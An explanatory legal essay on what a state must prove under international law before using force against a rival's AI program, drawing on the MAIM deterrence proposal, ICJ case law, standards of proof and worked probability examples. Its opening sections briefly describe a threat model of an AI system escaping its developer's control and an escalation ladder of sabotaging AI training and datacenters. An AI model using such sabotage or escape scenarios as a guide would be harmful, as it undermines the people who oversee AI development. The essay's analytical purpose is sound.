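# Proving the case for force against a foreign AI program

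## What a state must prove before using force, and who judges it

International law forbids states from using force against one another, with narrow exceptions, and a state that relies on an exception has to show that the facts fit it. Suppose State A believes that State B is secretly building an AI system that could overpower A or escape B's control. A considers hacking the project or firing missiles at the datacenter where B is developing the system. If B denies everything, other governments have to decide whether to believe A, and on what evidence.

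The scenario comes from a current proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that no great power will wait quietly while a rival approaches superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that controlled such a system could dominate every other state, and one that lost control of it could endanger them all, so the others have a motive to disable the project before it finishes. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Their example of an escalation ladder starts with espionage against AI developers, followed by covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a model's training, in the manner of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. The next steps are open cyberattacks on datacenters and power plants,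 then physical strikes, which they think are probably unnecessary, and finally wider hostilities. If every power knows that its rivals can do this, none should dare to race for a monopoly. The threat also gives states leverage to demand inspections, so that they need not rely on spying alone when deciding whether to attack.

How likely this is remains guesswork. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), puts the chance that sabotage or the threat of it will slow American AI development by at least six months at about 25 percent. He notes that cyberattacks are already normal between rival states, while physical strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside current norms. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that once governments grasp the danger they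 will have little difficulty justifying sabotage at home and abroad. They may be right about the politics, but a new norm would only change which facts a state must prove. Even if every government agreed that a solo race to superintelligence was an act of war, A would still have to show that B was running one.

### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits members from threatening or using force against any state. The Charter has two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The United States and China can each veto a Council resolution, so State A would almost certainly have to rely on Article 51 in a contest between the leading AI powers.

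Some hostile acts against an AI project do not count as force. The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018) interprets Article 2(4) of the UN Charter as covering armed or physical force but not economic pressure, though other kinds of coercion may still break the separate rule against intervening in another state's affairs. The report accepts that certain cyber operations may challenge this distinction. A missile strike that destroys a datacenter is plainly force, but a hack that spoils a training run without damaging any equipment is much harder to classify. If the hack is not force, the state responsible does not need to plead self-defence.

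Article 51's trigger, an "armed attack", is narrower still. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, reserved the term for the gravest uses of force and measured gravity by scale and effects. The International Law Association committee thinks the threshold is not very high in practice, and would include most force likely to cause casualties or significant property damage. RULAC's *Use of force*, an online legal reference, points to the UN General Assembly's definition of aggression, whose examples include bombardment but nothing resembling weapons research. B's construction work would therefore hardly qualify as an armed attack on A. A's missile probably would qualify as an armed attack on B, and if A's justification failed, B would have the right of self-defence.

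The timing of an attack matters as much as its gravity. A would have its easiest case if B had already attacked it, for example by using an AI system to wreck A's power grid, and people had died. A could then use force to stop the attack and, on a wider view that the committee finds well supported, to prevent further attacks it had reason to expect.

Anticipatory self-defence is the use of force against an attack that is said to be about to happen. States and scholars dispute its legality because the English text of Article 51 refers to an attack that "occurs". The committee saw growing support for a right to act against manifestly imminent attacks, but no clear majority on either side. It would want any claim of that right to rest on "objectively verifiable indicators". Preventive force is aimed at a danger that may arise later. The George W. Bush administration claimed a right to use it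 after September 11, 2001, but very few others accepted the claim, and later US policy again required an imminent attack.

Sabotaging an unfinished AI system looks like preventive force. Hendrycks and Khoja try to close the gap by arguing that states will see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. That is hard to fit into Article 51 even for lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defence, since they require an imminent armed attack. B could be weeks from finishing a very powerful system without having planned any attack with it. (Lawyers also disagree about how close an attack has to be.)

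### Burden and standard of proof

The legal scholar Vidmar explains that self-defence works as a justification because Article 2(4) makes force wrongful on its face. The state offering that justification bears the burden of proving it, as the Open University's teaching text *Criteria for self-defence* also states.

The burden of proof is easy to confuse with the standard of proof. In the terms of *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, the standard is the amount of evidence that a claim needs, and the burden settles which party has to supply it. Suppose A produces satellite photographs of a large new building, plus one defector who says that it houses an AI built to attack A's power grid. B replies that the building runs weather forecasts. An impartial judge hears both sides and thinks A's account 70 percent likely. If the standard is "more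 likely than not", A wins. If the judge has to be nearly certain, A loses on exactly the same evidence. Now suppose that the judge is split evenly. A loses under either standard, because A carries the burden. Had B carried the burden of showing that its building was harmless, B would have lost. (Courts do not usually put numbers on these things, but the logic is the same.)

Secrecy and hardened datacenters do not seem enough to confirm that a rival has belligerent intentions. A state with a dangerous project would refuse inspectors, but so might a state guarding trade secrets or ordinary military plans, and a state whose datacenters have just been attacked has an innocent reason to harden them. A government that faces a secretive rival will nonetheless be tempted to make the rival prove its innocence. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this when they write that if a rival hardens its project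 and dismisses demands for transparency, even after early rounds of sabotage, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

States were asking attackers to justify their use of force before the UN Charter existed. In December 1837, during a rebellion in Canada, British forces crossed into US territory at night and set fire to the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying the rebels. They towed it into the current, and it went over Niagara Falls. At least one American died. Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied in a letter of 24 April 1841 that it "will be for that Government to show" a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation" (reproduced in *Docking the Caroline*, Green 2006). He repeated the passage to Lord Ashburton, the British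 envoy, on 27 July 1842.

Webster said Britain had to show that a warning to the people on board would have been impracticable or useless, that its men could not have waited for daylight or separated the innocent from the guilty, and that seizing the ship would not have been enough. Ashburton replied that the two governments agreed perfectly on the general principles of law and maintained that the facts met them, so the dispute was about proof. Green concludes that Webster's formula is not part of today's customary law (the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding), though he finds it extremely useful for understanding that law. Some scholars think Ashburton accepted the formula only as a diplomatic concession. Webster's questions apply with little change to an attack on a datacenter, where they become whether A could have warned B, waited, spared the bystanders,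 or done something less drastic.

### The facts State A would have to establish

For a strike on B's project, the claim of self-defence breaks down into at least six facts.

1. The project exists. A has to show that B is building a system of the kind alleged, in a field where outsiders have trouble telling how far a developer has got.

2. State B is responsible for it. A private company may be doing the work, and Delaney observes that private companies make many of the key decisions in American AI development. In 2005 the International Court of Justice rejected Uganda's reliance on a series of attacks from Congolese territory because the evidence did not tie them to the Congolese state. Lawyers still argue over whether a state may use force against a private group abroad that acts on its own.

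3. The project is dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons for alarm, and each needs its own evidence. To show that B would use the system against others, A needs to know B's plans and what the system can do. To show that B would lose control of it, A needs to know about B's safeguards. The activity that they most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Delaney finds even that line fuzzy, because automation creeps up by degrees.

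4. An armed attack has occurred or is imminent. A might point to a run of smaller incidents, such as AI-assisted break-ins to its networks, and ask others to count them together. The International Law Association committee found some support for this, not entirely consistent. In 2003 the International Court of Justice decided *Oil Platforms*, a case that Iran had brought over American attacks on its oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. The Court considered a series of incidents that the United States blamed on Iran together and still saw no armed attack on the United States.

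5. Force is necessary and proportionate. Necessity means that no peaceful measure would have protected A in time, and that A used no more force than it needed. If a cyberattack would have done the job, A will have trouble defending a missile. If the danger is an accident that B also wants to avoid, a warning might have been enough. Proportionality is a further test, in which others weigh the harm that A caused against its legitimate aim of halting or preventing the attack.

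6. The site is the right one. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections partly to keep states from attacking datacenters that merely run consumer services. An error here would undo A's case even if everything else in it were true.

A's case can fail at any one of these six points, so A can be confident of each and still much less sure of the whole case. If A were 90 percent sure of each point, and the points were independent, it would be only about 53 percent sure of all six (0.9 to the sixth power). The points are not really independent, since a single intercepted order to attack could support several of them, so the true figure could be a good deal higher. But a government that reviews the points one at a time can easily overlook how much lower its confidence in all six together should be.

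### Who judges

A state that fears an attack first decides for itself whether to use force. A jurist quoted in the law journal JUSTICE accepts that this is unavoidable, but says an impartial body ought to make the final decision on legality. The International Law Association committee also warns that states may have to produce evidence of necessity afterwards, to the Security Council or elsewhere.

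On paper, the Security Council is the first body to hear a state's case, because Article 51 requires the state to report its measures of self-defence to the Council immediately. States do this by letter, and Article 51 does not specify what evidence the letter must contain, so A could send a page of assertions. Council members can then question A in public, and they can accept one part of a claim while doubting another. During the 2006 conflict between Israel and Hezbollah, eleven of the fifteen members appeared to support Israel's claim of self-defence, but many of the states that took this view worried about the proportionality of its response. The Council can also demand a ceasefire. A's right to use force ends once the Council has taken measures that actually deal with the threat, though a resolution that only condemned B would not end it.

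Only the International Court of Justice would test A's evidence as a trial does. It hears both sides, can ask for documents, and gives written reasons for its findings. But it can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented, and Vidmar calls the lack of a centralised compulsory jurisdiction a potent problem in international law. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, during the *Nicaragua* case, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted it generally. States can also attach conditions to their consent. In *Nicaragua*, an American reservation about multilateral treaties led the Court to decide the case under customary law instead of the Charter.

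The injured state may not want a legal dispute either. In 1985 French agents bombed the ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand, killing one person and causing serious damage. The International Law Association committee cites the bombing when explaining that a state's silence about Article 2(4) may reflect a political choice and does not prove that the act fell short of force. B might also stay silent if a lawsuit would require it to describe its AI project to a court.

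The remaining audiences have no power to rule on the law. Allies can ask to see the intelligence in private before they lend A their bases, airspace or votes. A legislature can hold hearings, refuse money or press the government for an inquiry. The answers may come very late. The Dutch government's inquiry into the 2003 Iraq war reported in 2010, and the British government's in 2016. The public usually sees the least evidence and reacts the fastest. The *Caroline* raid caused uproar in New York State years before Webster set out what Britain had to show. An American court later tried Alexander McLeod, a British-Canadian, over his alleged part in the raid, and acquitted him on the evidence.

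Covert sabotage would let A avoid facing most of these audiences for a while. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the risk of sabotage can deter a rival even if no one can trace the saboteur. But a state that hides its part cannot send an Article 51 letter. If B later traces the attack to A, A will have to plead self-defence without having reported it. The International Law Association committee thinks that a missing report does not make lawful self-defence unlawful, but that others could use the omission as evidence that A was not defending itself.

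## How certain the proof must be

A state that pleads self-defence carries the burden of proof, but it cannot know in advance how much evidence will be enough. The International Court of Justice has decided several cases about the use of force without stating a standard of proof for self-defence. It has asked for "convincing", "conclusive" and "sufficient" evidence but has not explained how these differ.

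Tomka, a former president of the International Court of Justice, and Proulx call flexibility the rule of thumb for evidence there in *The Evidentiary Practice of the World Court* (2015). The Court's Statute lets it arrange the taking of evidence as it sees fit, and states may submit almost any kind of material. Judgments are final, so a state that guesses wrong about the standard of proof cannot appeal.

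In *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, James Green distinguishes four standards of proof. Prima facie evidence merely points towards a claim. The balance of probabilities, also called the preponderance of the evidence, requires the claim to be more likely true than false. Clear and convincing evidence makes it substantially more likely than not. Proof beyond reasonable doubt makes it virtually indisputable, and the Court calls a similar standard "fully conclusive" evidence.

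Suppose State A claims that State B is training an AI system to attack power grids. A purchase order for a huge number of chips and a research paper by one of B's engineers on grid software might count as prima facie evidence. With testimony from a defector as well, A could prove its claim on the balance of probabilities. If A also had B's training plans, and a separate source confirmed that they were genuine, the evidence might be clear and convincing. To prove its claim beyond reasonable doubt, A would have to rule out every reasonable innocent explanation, including that B was building the system to test its own defences.

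### What the Court has asked for

The International Court of Justice (1949) dealt with the problem in its first judgment on the merits. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers, the *Saumarez* and the *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and British sailors died. Three weeks later, the Royal Navy swept the channel and cut twenty-two mines loose. Britain told the Court that Albania had laid the mines itself, or that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, or at least that Albania had known about them.

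Britain offered no evidence that Albania had laid the mines itself, and the Court spent little time on that claim. To support its theory that Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's collusion, Britain had a witness, Lieutenant-Commander Kovacic. He said that he had seen men loading mines onto two Yugoslav minesweepers at the port of Sibenik, and that the ships left around 18 October and came back a few days after the explosions. The Court sent two naval officers to Sibenik to check. It then held that his account, true or not, fell short of "decisive legal proof" that these ships had laid mines off Albania. He had not seen them do it, and what he had heard from other people was only allegation. The Court said that a "charge of such exceptional gravity" as collusion needed "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

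The judges did not say what degree that was. Judge Krylov argued for a very high standard in a dissent that Just Security's *Self-Defense in International Law* (2019) quotes: "one cannot condemn a State on the basis of probabilities". Taken literally, this standard would make most intelligence useless in court, because intelligence rarely establishes more than probabilities.

*Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) was closer to a modern covert conflict. The United States had armed and financed the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government, and claimed to be defending Nicaragua's neighbours. It then withdrew from the case, so the Court had to test Nicaragua's evidence without an opposing party. The Court required the same degree of certainty as in its earlier cases and wanted the facts "supported by convincing evidence". Elsewhere in the judgment it called evidence "insufficient",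 but it never said how much would be enough.

In *Nicaragua*, the Court named secrecy as one of its chief difficulties and was willing to draw inferences, but it still rejected Nicaragua's hardest claim. It found no "clear evidence" that the United States had controlled the contras closely enough to be responsible for everything they did. It did hold the United States responsible for mining Nicaraguan harbours through the CIA. Nicaragua relied partly on public statements by American officials, and Bills (2025) notes in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ* that the Court gave particular weight to admissions against the speaker's own interest. A public boast by one of B's ministers could therefore be stronger evidence for State A than many satellite images.

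In *Armed Activities* (2005) the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda, which had sent troops into Congolese territory and claimed self-defence against rebels based there. The Court set out to identify the facts that were "convincingly established by the evidence". A sketch map of Ugandan positions in eastern Congo did not meet that test. The Court also did not find Uganda's evidence of Congolese support for the rebels "weighty and convincing". For other allegations in the same judgment, such as looting by Ugandan soldiers, the Court spoke of "persuasive" or "sufficient" evidence.

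Green finds the standard of proof inconsistent in *Armed Activities*, a judgment some commentators welcomed as finally bringing order to the subject. On his reading, the Court required clear and convincing evidence of some alleged armed attacks but accepted much less for others. For a Ugandan air operation at Kitona, for instance, it seemed to ask only whether Uganda was more likely than not to be responsible. He does not accuse the Court of bias, because both sides gained and lost from these shifts, but he thinks a charge of arbitrariness would be fair. He also warns that inferring a standard from scattered adjectives may read too much into them. That warning applies to his own conclusions too, and his Kitona example rests mostly on what the Court left out.

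The Court was clearest about the standard in a case that had nothing to do with self-defence. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), Bosnia and Herzegovina accused Serbia and Montenegro of genocide. The Court held that "charges of exceptional gravity" against a state "must be proved by evidence that is fully conclusive". For the lesser charge of failing to prevent or punish genocide, it asked for proof "at a high level of certainty". It found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had failed to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica. (The two duties also differ in content, so the standard of proof does not explain the split result alone.)

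The case law up to 2025 has not settled the standard of proof for self-defence. Bills finds that the Court has no formal standard for cases about force, although in practice it expects more than a balance of probabilities. She thinks it does this to protect states from the political and reputational damage of a wrong finding. The Court requires less proof where less is at stake for the parties, and in boundary disputes it may simply choose the version that the evidence makes most plausible. Judge Higgins complained in *Oil Platforms* that the Court should at least state the standard it is applying.

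State A would therefore probably need convincing evidence, and it might need more. A would be accusing B of preparing an armed attack, which is among the most serious accusations one state can make against another, and B's lawyers would surely quote the passage about exceptional gravity. Whether only genocide cases require "fully conclusive" proof is debatable, because the words "exceptional gravity" came from a case about mines and the Court has never listed the charges that qualify.

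### Evidence behind a closed border

In *Corfu Channel*, Britain did much better with its most modest claim than with its others. That claim was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. Most of the evidence for it was in territory Albania controlled. A state that accuses another over a closed AI program has the same problem, because the accused state controls most of the evidence.

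Control of the territory did not by itself prove that Albania knew what was happening there, and it did not shift the burden of proof. But the Court accepted that victims of unlawful acts often cannot get direct proof from another state's territory, so it allowed them "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The Court said such evidence deserved special weight when it formed "a series of facts linked together and leading logically to a single conclusion".

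The facts against Albania did link together. It had kept a close watch on the channel since at least May 1946, when its coastal batteries fired towards two British cruisers. An officer acting as coastal commander just before the explosions testified that he had received an order that lookout posts were to tell him of every movement in the channel. After the Royal Navy swept the mines, Albania protested strongly about the sweeping but not about the minefield, although laying it without Albania's permission would have seriously violated its sovereignty. Greece appointed a commission to investigate the explosions, but Albania opened no inquiry. The Court also relied on naval experts who had inspected the site. It concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and it held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships.

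The inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". The Court let Britain use a wider range of evidence but required the same degree of certainty. Green reads the passage as a sudden drop from a high standard to a low one within a single page. That seems too harsh, since the reasonable-doubt condition comes in the very next paragraph. *Corfu Channel Case*, an editorial comment in a law journal, makes the stronger criticism that the allowance in practice shifted the burden of proof after all. Once Britain had shown how closely Albania watched the channel, Albania needed a good explanation for having missed the minelayers, and it had none.

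This would be a real help to State A, which could build its case from chip purchases, electricity use, the movements of scientists and B's public statements, without any documents from inside the datacenter. But Britain came to court with two damaged ships and mines that its sailors had pulled out of the water. Nobody doubted that someone had laid mines, so the Court had only to infer what Albania knew. A would be relying on inference to show that the dangerous program existed at all.

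The Court also made its allowance for the victim of a breach of international law, and training a large AI model is not in itself a breach. A's lawyers could answer that a threatened state has just as much trouble getting evidence as an injured one. That is a fair argument, but the Court did not decide it in *Corfu Channel*. They could also cite the Court's remark that a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory and cannot avoid this by pleading ignorance, but that remark also assumes that an unlawful act has already happened. If B refuses to answer questions about a datacenter, its refusal is only one more circumstance to weigh.

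The hardest condition for A to meet would be that the evidence lead to a "single conclusion". A minefield in a shipping channel has no commercial purpose, but a very large datacenter might be training a weapon or a chatbot, and much of the visible evidence would fit both. Britain had good evidence, yet it proved only that Albania knew about the mines, not that Albania had conspired with Yugoslavia. Similarly, A might show that B's government knew about an enormous training run and still fail to show that B meant to attack anyone with the result.

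### What scholars and governments propose

The law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell favours a standard of clear and convincing evidence for the use of force. Her *Rules of Evidence for the Use of Force* (2006) cites the 1941 *Trail Smelter* arbitration, in which the tribunal required "clear and convincing evidence" of injury from fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States. According to Green, she also found that the United States claimed "compelling" or "convincing" evidence when it bombed Libya in 1986, raided Iraq in 1993, and struck Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998.

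Green thinks this practice is significant, though one state's practice is far from enough to make customary law. Caution is also needed because a government that calls its evidence convincing may only be trying to convince people. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone and announced "indisputable" evidence that it had been in Iranian airspace, while the United States declared "beyond any doubt" that it had not. At least one of them was claiming near certainty for something false.

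Green reaches the same standard as O'Connell by rejecting the alternatives. He thinks a balance of probabilities is too weak, because a state that has established an armed attack may then use military force. Proof beyond reasonable doubt would be unrealistic for a government that really is under attack and has to respond. He also wants the Court to say openly which standard it uses. Some states claim self-defence dishonestly, and a vague standard makes that easier. It also leaves honest governments to decide whether to fight without knowing what they will later have to prove.

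Flexible standards of proof have defenders, and Green accepts them for international law in general. Judge Higgins wrote in *Oil Platforms* that "the graver the charge the more confidence there must be" in the evidence. A claim of genocide, for example, should need more proof than a claim about tariffs. But Green argues that this maxim makes no difference within self-defence, because the charge is always that the other side has committed an armed attack. That argument works well enough for attacks that have already happened but is less persuasive for anticipated ones. A border raid that is about to kill ten soldiers and a cyberattack that is about to cut off a country's electricity could both count as armed attacks, but many people would want to treat the evidence for them differently.

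Some governments use a formula written by Sir Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office. Under it, a state need not know where an attack will come or exactly what form it will take, as long as it has "a reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that one is imminent. The US State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, adopted these words in April 2016, followed by the British Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, in January 2017 and his Australian counterpart, George Brandis, that May. All three were justifying force against armed groups such as terrorist organisations, so applying the formula to another government's research program would extend it.

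Just Security calls the formula dangerously unclear and suspects that it may be weaker than the balance of probabilities. The International Criminal Court, for example, needs only a "reasonable basis" to open an investigation. But Bethlehem explained in a footnote that credible information, and all the information reasonably available, must reliably support the conclusion with "a high degree of confidence". The test is fairly strict if governments follow the footnote, but a one-sided intelligence summary might pass if they follow only the phrase they quote in speeches. Bethlehem also wrote of "information" rather than "evidence", as Just Security points out, so a government may act on an intercept that it could never show to a court.

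In a 2009 article on states suspected of having weapons of mass destruction, Matthew Waxman, an American law professor, also preferred a test of reasonableness to a fixed degree of proof. Such a test is attractive because uncertainty about a hidden weapons program may never go away, and a government has to decide anyway. Others then judge whether the decision made sense given what the government knew or could have found out at the time. Brandis described Australia's position in similar terms, saying that the government's view must rest on all the evidence available when it makes its assessment.

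The disagreement matters most when the state that used force turns out to be wrong. Suppose A has excellent evidence, destroys the datacenter, and later learns that the system inside was harmless. If the legal test is whether A's belief was reasonable, as in Waxman's approach, A might still have a defence. For Green, whether an armed attack occurred is an objective question of fact, so A's good faith would not change the answer.

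### Whether a graver threat needs less proof

One can reasonably argue that serious threats call for less proof. A school evacuates after a bomb threat even though most bomb threats are hoaxes, because an unnecessary evacuation wastes an afternoon, while ignoring a real bomb could kill hundreds of people. If B's AI system could destroy or enslave a country, a government that waits for clear and convincing evidence may not get it before the disaster happens.

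A little algebra makes the argument easier to assess. Let p be the probability that B's project is dangerous. Let C be the harm of striking a harmless project, and L the harm of sparing a dangerous one. If A strikes, the chance that the project was harmless is 1 − p, so the expected harm is (1 − p)C. If A holds back, the expected harm is pL. Striking does less expected harm when

(1 − p)C < pL

Adding pC to both sides gives C < p(C + L), and dividing by C + L gives

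p > C/(C + L)

So the threshold depends only on how the two harms compare.

| Comparison of the harms | Probability above which A should strike |
|---|---|
| C = 9L | 90% |
| C = L | 50% |
| L = 9C | 10% |
| L = 99C | 1% |

The 50 percent row is the balance of probabilities, which makes sense if wrongly finding against a state is as bad as failing to condemn a guilty one. A court that insists on near certainty treats the first mistake as much worse. Judge Higgins and a worried defence minister could therefore agree on the arithmetic but disagree about which mistake is worse.

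The derivation depends on several large assumptions. A must know p, C and L, and must measure both harms on the same scale. It must care only about expected harm, so that causing a death counts the same as failing to prevent one. And p must cover every fact that A has to prove, not just the most alarming one.

The formula also assumes that a strike on a dangerous project always works and causes no harm itself. Suppose instead that a strike does harm C whether or not the project is dangerous, and stops a dangerous project only with probability s. The expected harm of striking is then C + p(1 − s)L, and A should strike only if p > C/(sL). With L = 9C and a strike that works half the time, the threshold rises from 10 percent to about 22 percent. A success rate well below 100 percent is plausible because B may have copied the model to another site.

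Besides striking or doing nothing, A could warn B, ask for inspections, or wait another month for better intelligence. A 12 percent chance of disaster might exceed a 10 percent threshold and still not justify a strike if an inspection next week would settle the question.

Even if the assumptions hold, A's values for C and L need proof as much as p does. If A raises its estimate of L from 9C to 99C, the threshold falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about B's project. If A claims that the loss would be infinite, the threshold falls to zero and A needs no evidence. Claims about human extinction have nearly the same effect.

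C is also hard to estimate, because it includes the deaths in the strike, B's retaliation and the war that might follow. If hitting a harmless datacenter carried a serious risk of nuclear war, C might be as large as L, and the threshold would be back at 50 percent. Governments also don't weigh these harms impartially. If A counts harm to B's people at a tenth of its real size, while L stays at nine times the true C, the threshold drops from 10 percent to about 1.1 percent.

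B can do the same calculation. Suppose A and B both run large AI projects, both put L at 9C, and each sees a 15 percent chance that the other's project is dangerous. Each then has a reason to strike, even if both projects are harmless. Each can also work out that the other has a reason to strike, which is a reason to strike first. A careful government would include the damage from setting a bad precedent in C, since a rule that lets it act on a 15 percent suspicion lets everyone else do so too. But that damage is hard to quantify and easy to leave out.

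Many strikes would hit harmless projects. If A strikes whenever p exceeds 10 percent, up to nine strikes in ten may do so, though the share would be lower if many cases were well above the threshold. With a 1 percent threshold, the figure is up to 99 in 100. These error rates follow from the formula. When L = 9C, nine strikes on harmless projects do as much harm as sparing one dangerous project, so the formula weighs them equally.

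Someone who accepts the assumptions and the numbers may find the trade worthwhile, but it would be strange to say that A had proved its case against the nine. The formula can show when acting on a suspicion does less expected harm than ignoring it, but it does not turn the suspicion into proof. A could honestly say that it saw a 12 percent chance of catastrophe and found that risk unacceptable, but not that it had convincing evidence of an imminent attack. *Corfu Channel*, *Nicaragua* and *Armed Activities* all suggest that the Court would want that evidence.

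### How evidence moves the probability

Whatever threshold A chooses, it needs a sensible way to estimate p. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 foreign AI projects are dangerous. Before A learns anything about a particular project, the chance that it is dangerous is 10 percent, which statisticians call the prior. A's intelligence service then looks for a warning sign, such as a developer cutting its datacenter off from the internet. The sign appears in 80 percent of dangerous projects and in 15 percent of harmless ones, whose developers may only be worried about hackers.

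The sign will appear in 80 of the 100 dangerous projects and in 135 of the 900 harmless ones. A project with the sign therefore has about a 37 percent chance of being dangerous (80 out of 215). People can easily mistake the 80 percent detection rate for this probability if they forget how many harmless projects there are.

A government with a 10 percent threshold would now strike. If it struck all 215 projects, 135 of the strikes would hit harmless ones. The same evidence would not be enough in court, even on the balance of probabilities.

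Now suppose A finds a different warning sign with the same error rates, and that the two signs are independent. It will appear in 64 of the remaining 80 dangerous projects and in about 20 of the 135 harmless ones. The probability rises to 64 out of about 84, or 76 percent. That passes the balance of probabilities, and some judges might call it clear and convincing. A third independent sign would bring it to about 94 percent. (In terms of odds, each sign multiplies them by 0.80/0.15, or about 5.3, starting from odds of 1 to 9.)

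The prior matters a great deal. If only 1 percent of projects were dangerous, the first sign would raise the probability to about 5 percent, and both signs together would raise it to about 22 percent. Two honest analysts can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same intelligence because they started with different priors. A also has to count the signs that fail to appear. If A checks a project for the first sign and doesn't find it, the probability that the project is dangerous falls from the original 10 percent to about 2.5 percent.

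Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If the second sign were armed guards at the gate, a company worried about trade secrets might well have both the guards and the isolated network for the same innocent reason. The guards would then add less evidence than the calculation assumes, and the true probability would be below 76 percent.

The extreme case is a second report from the same source. An informant tells A's intelligence service that B's project is dangerous, then tells an allied service, which passes the story on to A as its own. Assume his story has the same error rates as the warning sign. All 215 projects that produced his first report also produce the second, because he is only repeating himself. Of those projects, 80 are dangerous and 135 harmless, so the probability that B's is dangerous is still 37 percent. The American case against Iraq in 2003 relied repeatedly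 on a single informant.

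## Proving an attack that has not happened yet

In *Corfu Channel*, Britain had to explain damage that had already happened. A state that strikes first has no such damage to show, because the attack that would justify its strike has not happened and, if the strike works, never will. Suppose State A destroys State B's datacenter and no attack on A follows. A will say the strike prevented one, and B will say none was coming. The absence of an attack is consistent with both accounts, so A's case depends on what it knew before the strike.

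A has to show that B was capable of an attack and intended one, that the attack was imminent, and that A would have had no later chance to stop it. Capability is usually the easiest to document, since satellites, customs records and inspectors can reveal weapons and factories. Intent may be known only to a few people, so outsiders have to infer it from intercepts, war plans, defectors and public threats. Engelsberg Ideas' *The rights and wrongs of self-defence* argues that proving imminent intent requires an almost unobtainable understanding of the enemy's choices, as well as the false assumption that nothing else could stop the attack.

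Preparations, such as fuelled missiles or a dated order, are evidence of when an attack will come. Proving that there will be no later chance to stop it is more unusual, because much of the evidence is about A, the state making the case for force, rather than B, its target. A has to show what its own weapons could still reach next year and whether its own diplomats had run out of options. B will struggle to contradict A on these points, and A has a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

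Governments are tempted to prove only that a state could attack and to assume that it will. The United States rejected that reasoning in 1981, when it joined a unanimous Security Council resolution condemning Israel's bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility. It held that nobody had shown Iraq to be launching or planning an attack, and that the capacity to destroy another state was not "a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". Brian Finucane, a lawyer who has helped draft American letters to the Council, quotes those words in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026).

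### What each view of imminence requires

On the strict reading of Article 51, A may use force only once an armed attack has begun. O'Connell applied that reading to the 2025 strikes on Iran in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*. A would have to prove that an attack took place, that it was grave enough, and that B was responsible. Evidence of a future attack would not be enough, however strong it was. This reading avoids disputes about predictions, but it could require a country to wait for a first attack that destroys it. The United States and many other governments therefore claim a right to act earlier.

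The narrow view of imminence lets A act first only against an attack it can describe. According to *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a state that acts in anticipation must be almost sure that an attack is coming, and almost sure who will launch it, when and where. Webster's *Caroline* formula, which allows force only when there is "no moment for deliberation", is similarly demanding. A would probably satisfy this test if it intercepted an order to shut down its power grid on Friday and found B's hackers already inside the control systems. Showing only that B had an AI system capable of shutting down the grid would not be enough.

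A broader view asks when A will lose its last good chance to defend itself. Its best-known statement comes from Bethlehem (2012), in *Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State’s Right of Self-Defense*, which deals with armed groups, not states. He lists five factors, and the Obama administration repeated them in a report of December 2016:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
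- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
- the likely scale of the harm
- the likelihood of a later opportunity to act effectively with less collateral damage

The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential guide to the law of cyber operations, reports that most of its experts also rejected a test based only on how soon an attack would come. They preferred to ask whether the state was in its "last feasible window of opportunity" to defend itself.

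Bethlehem's formula requires less detail about the coming attack, and Oxford Research Group's *The devil is in the detail* objects that the British government, by adopting it, seems to have accepted a wider margin for error. That worry is fair, but while the last-window view requires less proof of timing than the narrow view, it relies much more on the claim that later action would fail. That claim is a prediction too, and A has to support it.

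None of these views comes with a list of acceptable evidence. The table infers what A would need in the power-grid case.

| What A must prove | Strict reading | Narrow imminence | Last window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The attack itself is the proof | A system that B can use now | A system that B could use before A can act again |
| Intent | Largely inferred from the attack | An order or firm decision to attack | Plans, threats and past attacks that make an attack probable |
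| Timing | The attack has begun | A near-certain date and target | No date, but evidence that the window is closing |
| No later chance | Only force will stop the attack | No time for warnings or talks | Later defence, talks or sabotage would fail |

The last-window view can turn into a case for preventive force without anyone noticing. The last chance to stop B from building a weapon usually comes well before the last chance to stop B from using it. If A proves only that the first chance is about to pass, it has shown that B will soon be able to attack, but not that B will do so. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic treats preventive action against future existential threats as a separate position, which he says most international lawyers find "legally untenable" (reported in Reader Supported News, *Israel's Attacks on Iran Amount to Crime of Aggression, Legal Scholars Say*).

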